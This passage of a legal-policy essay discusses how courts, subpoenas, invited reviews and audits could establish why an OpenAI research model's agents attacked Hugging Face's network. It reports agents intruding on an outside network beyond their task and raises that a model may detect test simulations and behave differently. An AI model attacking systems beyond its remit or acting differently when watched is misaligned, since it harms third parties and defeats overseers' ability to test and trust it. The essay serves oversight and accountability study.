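The best way to settle the dispute would be to run the model again under a court's supervision. Wijk and colleagues could not run it because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

Experts for both sides could give the model solvable and impossible tasks, with and without messages from other agents, in a test environment that includes a simulated copy of an outside company's network. Attacks on the network only during impossible tasks would support OpenAI's explanation, but if the model also attacked during solvable tasks, the problem would seem more general.

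Rare behaviour is hard to rule out. If an expert runs the model 200 times and sees no attack, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% level of confidence:

3 ÷ 200 = 1.5%.

At that rate, 20,000 agents would produce about 300 attackers. The experts would need about 30,000 clean runs to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. Tests of single agents would also not show what happens when hundreds of agents share their discoveries. And the model might recognise the simulation and behave differently.

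The judge would first have to decide whether to admit such a test. In Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California (2012), the California Supreme Court told trial judges to exclude expert opinions that rest on speculation or on reasons that do not support them. Under People v. Kelly (1976), the side offering a new scientific technique in California must also show that experts in the field generally accept it. Federal judges follow Daubert v. Merrell Dow (1993) and consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong.

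A simple count of what the model did would have the best chance of being admitted as evidence. For example, an expert could testify that the model entered the simulated network in 40 of 200 runs, and OpenAI's expert could repeat the test. An opinion that the model "wanted" to harm Hugging Face would be much easier to exclude, because no method of measuring what a model wants is accepted or has a known error rate. A judge who decides the case without a jury can admit a doubtful test and give it little weight.

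Using another AI's analysis as evidence is also difficult because nobody can cross-examine the software. In 2025 a committee of federal judges and lawyers published a draft rule that would hold machine-generated evidence to the same standard as expert testimony when no expert presents it. California's courts would not have to follow the rule, but OpenAI could use the same reasoning to challenge a summary written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

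### Whether liability encourages testing or silence

The threat of a lawsuit should make developers test more carefully, because a company cannot escape a negligence claim by refusing to look for risks that a reasonable developer would have foreseen. Careful records can also help a company defend itself.

But any test result or worried message can become evidence against a company, so companies have an incentive to know less. This has happened in cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a final report, or to leave out recommendations, for fear that a court would order the company to hand the report over. This left the companies with less information for fixing their systems.

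According to court filings made public in November 2025, Meta studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week and found that they felt less depressed and anxious. The plaintiffs say the company then ended the research and did not publish it. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. Whoever is right, an AI developer's lawyers could conclude that it is safer not to start a study that the company might later have to explain.

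Lawmakers could protect some of a developer's internal safety research from discovery. In Cloud v. Superior Court (1996), a California appeals court refused to create a general privilege for companies that examine their own conduct, but state law does protect hospitals' reviews of their doctors' mistakes. A similar law for AI could protect engineers' opinions and recommendations while leaving test results, logs and alerts open to discovery. Protecting everything would encourage frank research, but it would also prevent people harmed by the developer's AI agents from learning what the developer knew.

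Requiring developers to test their agents and keep the logs would help even more. A company would then gain nothing by choosing not to keep records, and a missing log would itself be a violation.

### Subpoenas, invited reviews and audits compared

Discovery is slow, and there are other ways to learn these facts. Wijk and colleagues published their review 28 days after agreeing on its terms with OpenAI, whereas a judge might not rule on California's first contested demand until March 2027.

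| | Discovery | Investigative subpoena | Invited review | Mandatory audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A lawsuit | An authority's suspicion | The developer's invitation | A legal requirement |
| Who sets its limits | The judge | The authority, unless a court narrows the demand | The developer | The law or a regulator |
| Can it reach employees' messages? | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer agrees | If the law says so |
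| Can outsiders test the model? | Perhaps, with a court order | Rarely | Only if the developer agrees | If the law says so |
| What the public learns | Mainly what the parties use in court | Little, unless the authority sues | A report that the developer can redact | Often a summary |
| Can it happen before any harm? | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A subpoena can come before discovery. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), from the Alabama Attorney General's Office, orders OpenAI to appear before that office rather than a judge. But California says its own subpoenas produced little before it sued.

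Invited reviewers understand models much better than most lawyers, and OpenAI's reviewers learned more about the agents' behaviour in a month than a court probably would in a year. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but nobody testified under oath, and OpenAI decided which questions were in scope. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of the review criticises these terms and suggests that the law should force companies to accept an investigation after a serious enough incident.

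METR's proposal is less drastic. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the "motives" behind the worst ones, or at least check the company's own investigation. If a law required this, investigators could ask the questions about training that OpenAI excluded.

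A mandatory audit could also examine a model before it hurt anyone. An auditor in June could have checked whether the sandboxes had a path to the internet and whether anyone was monitoring the agents' reasoning. That would have helped Hugging Face far more than a judgment several years later. The audit would have to cover unreleased models, since the research model was never meant for sale, and the auditor should not depend on the developer for future work.

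An auditor's written warning could become strong evidence in a later lawsuit. If a developer received a warning in June and ran the same test in July, a plaintiff could use the warning to show what the company knew, and would not have to reconstruct it from employees' messages. Lawsuits would still be necessary, because an auditor usually cannot compensate a victim or question a manager under oath.
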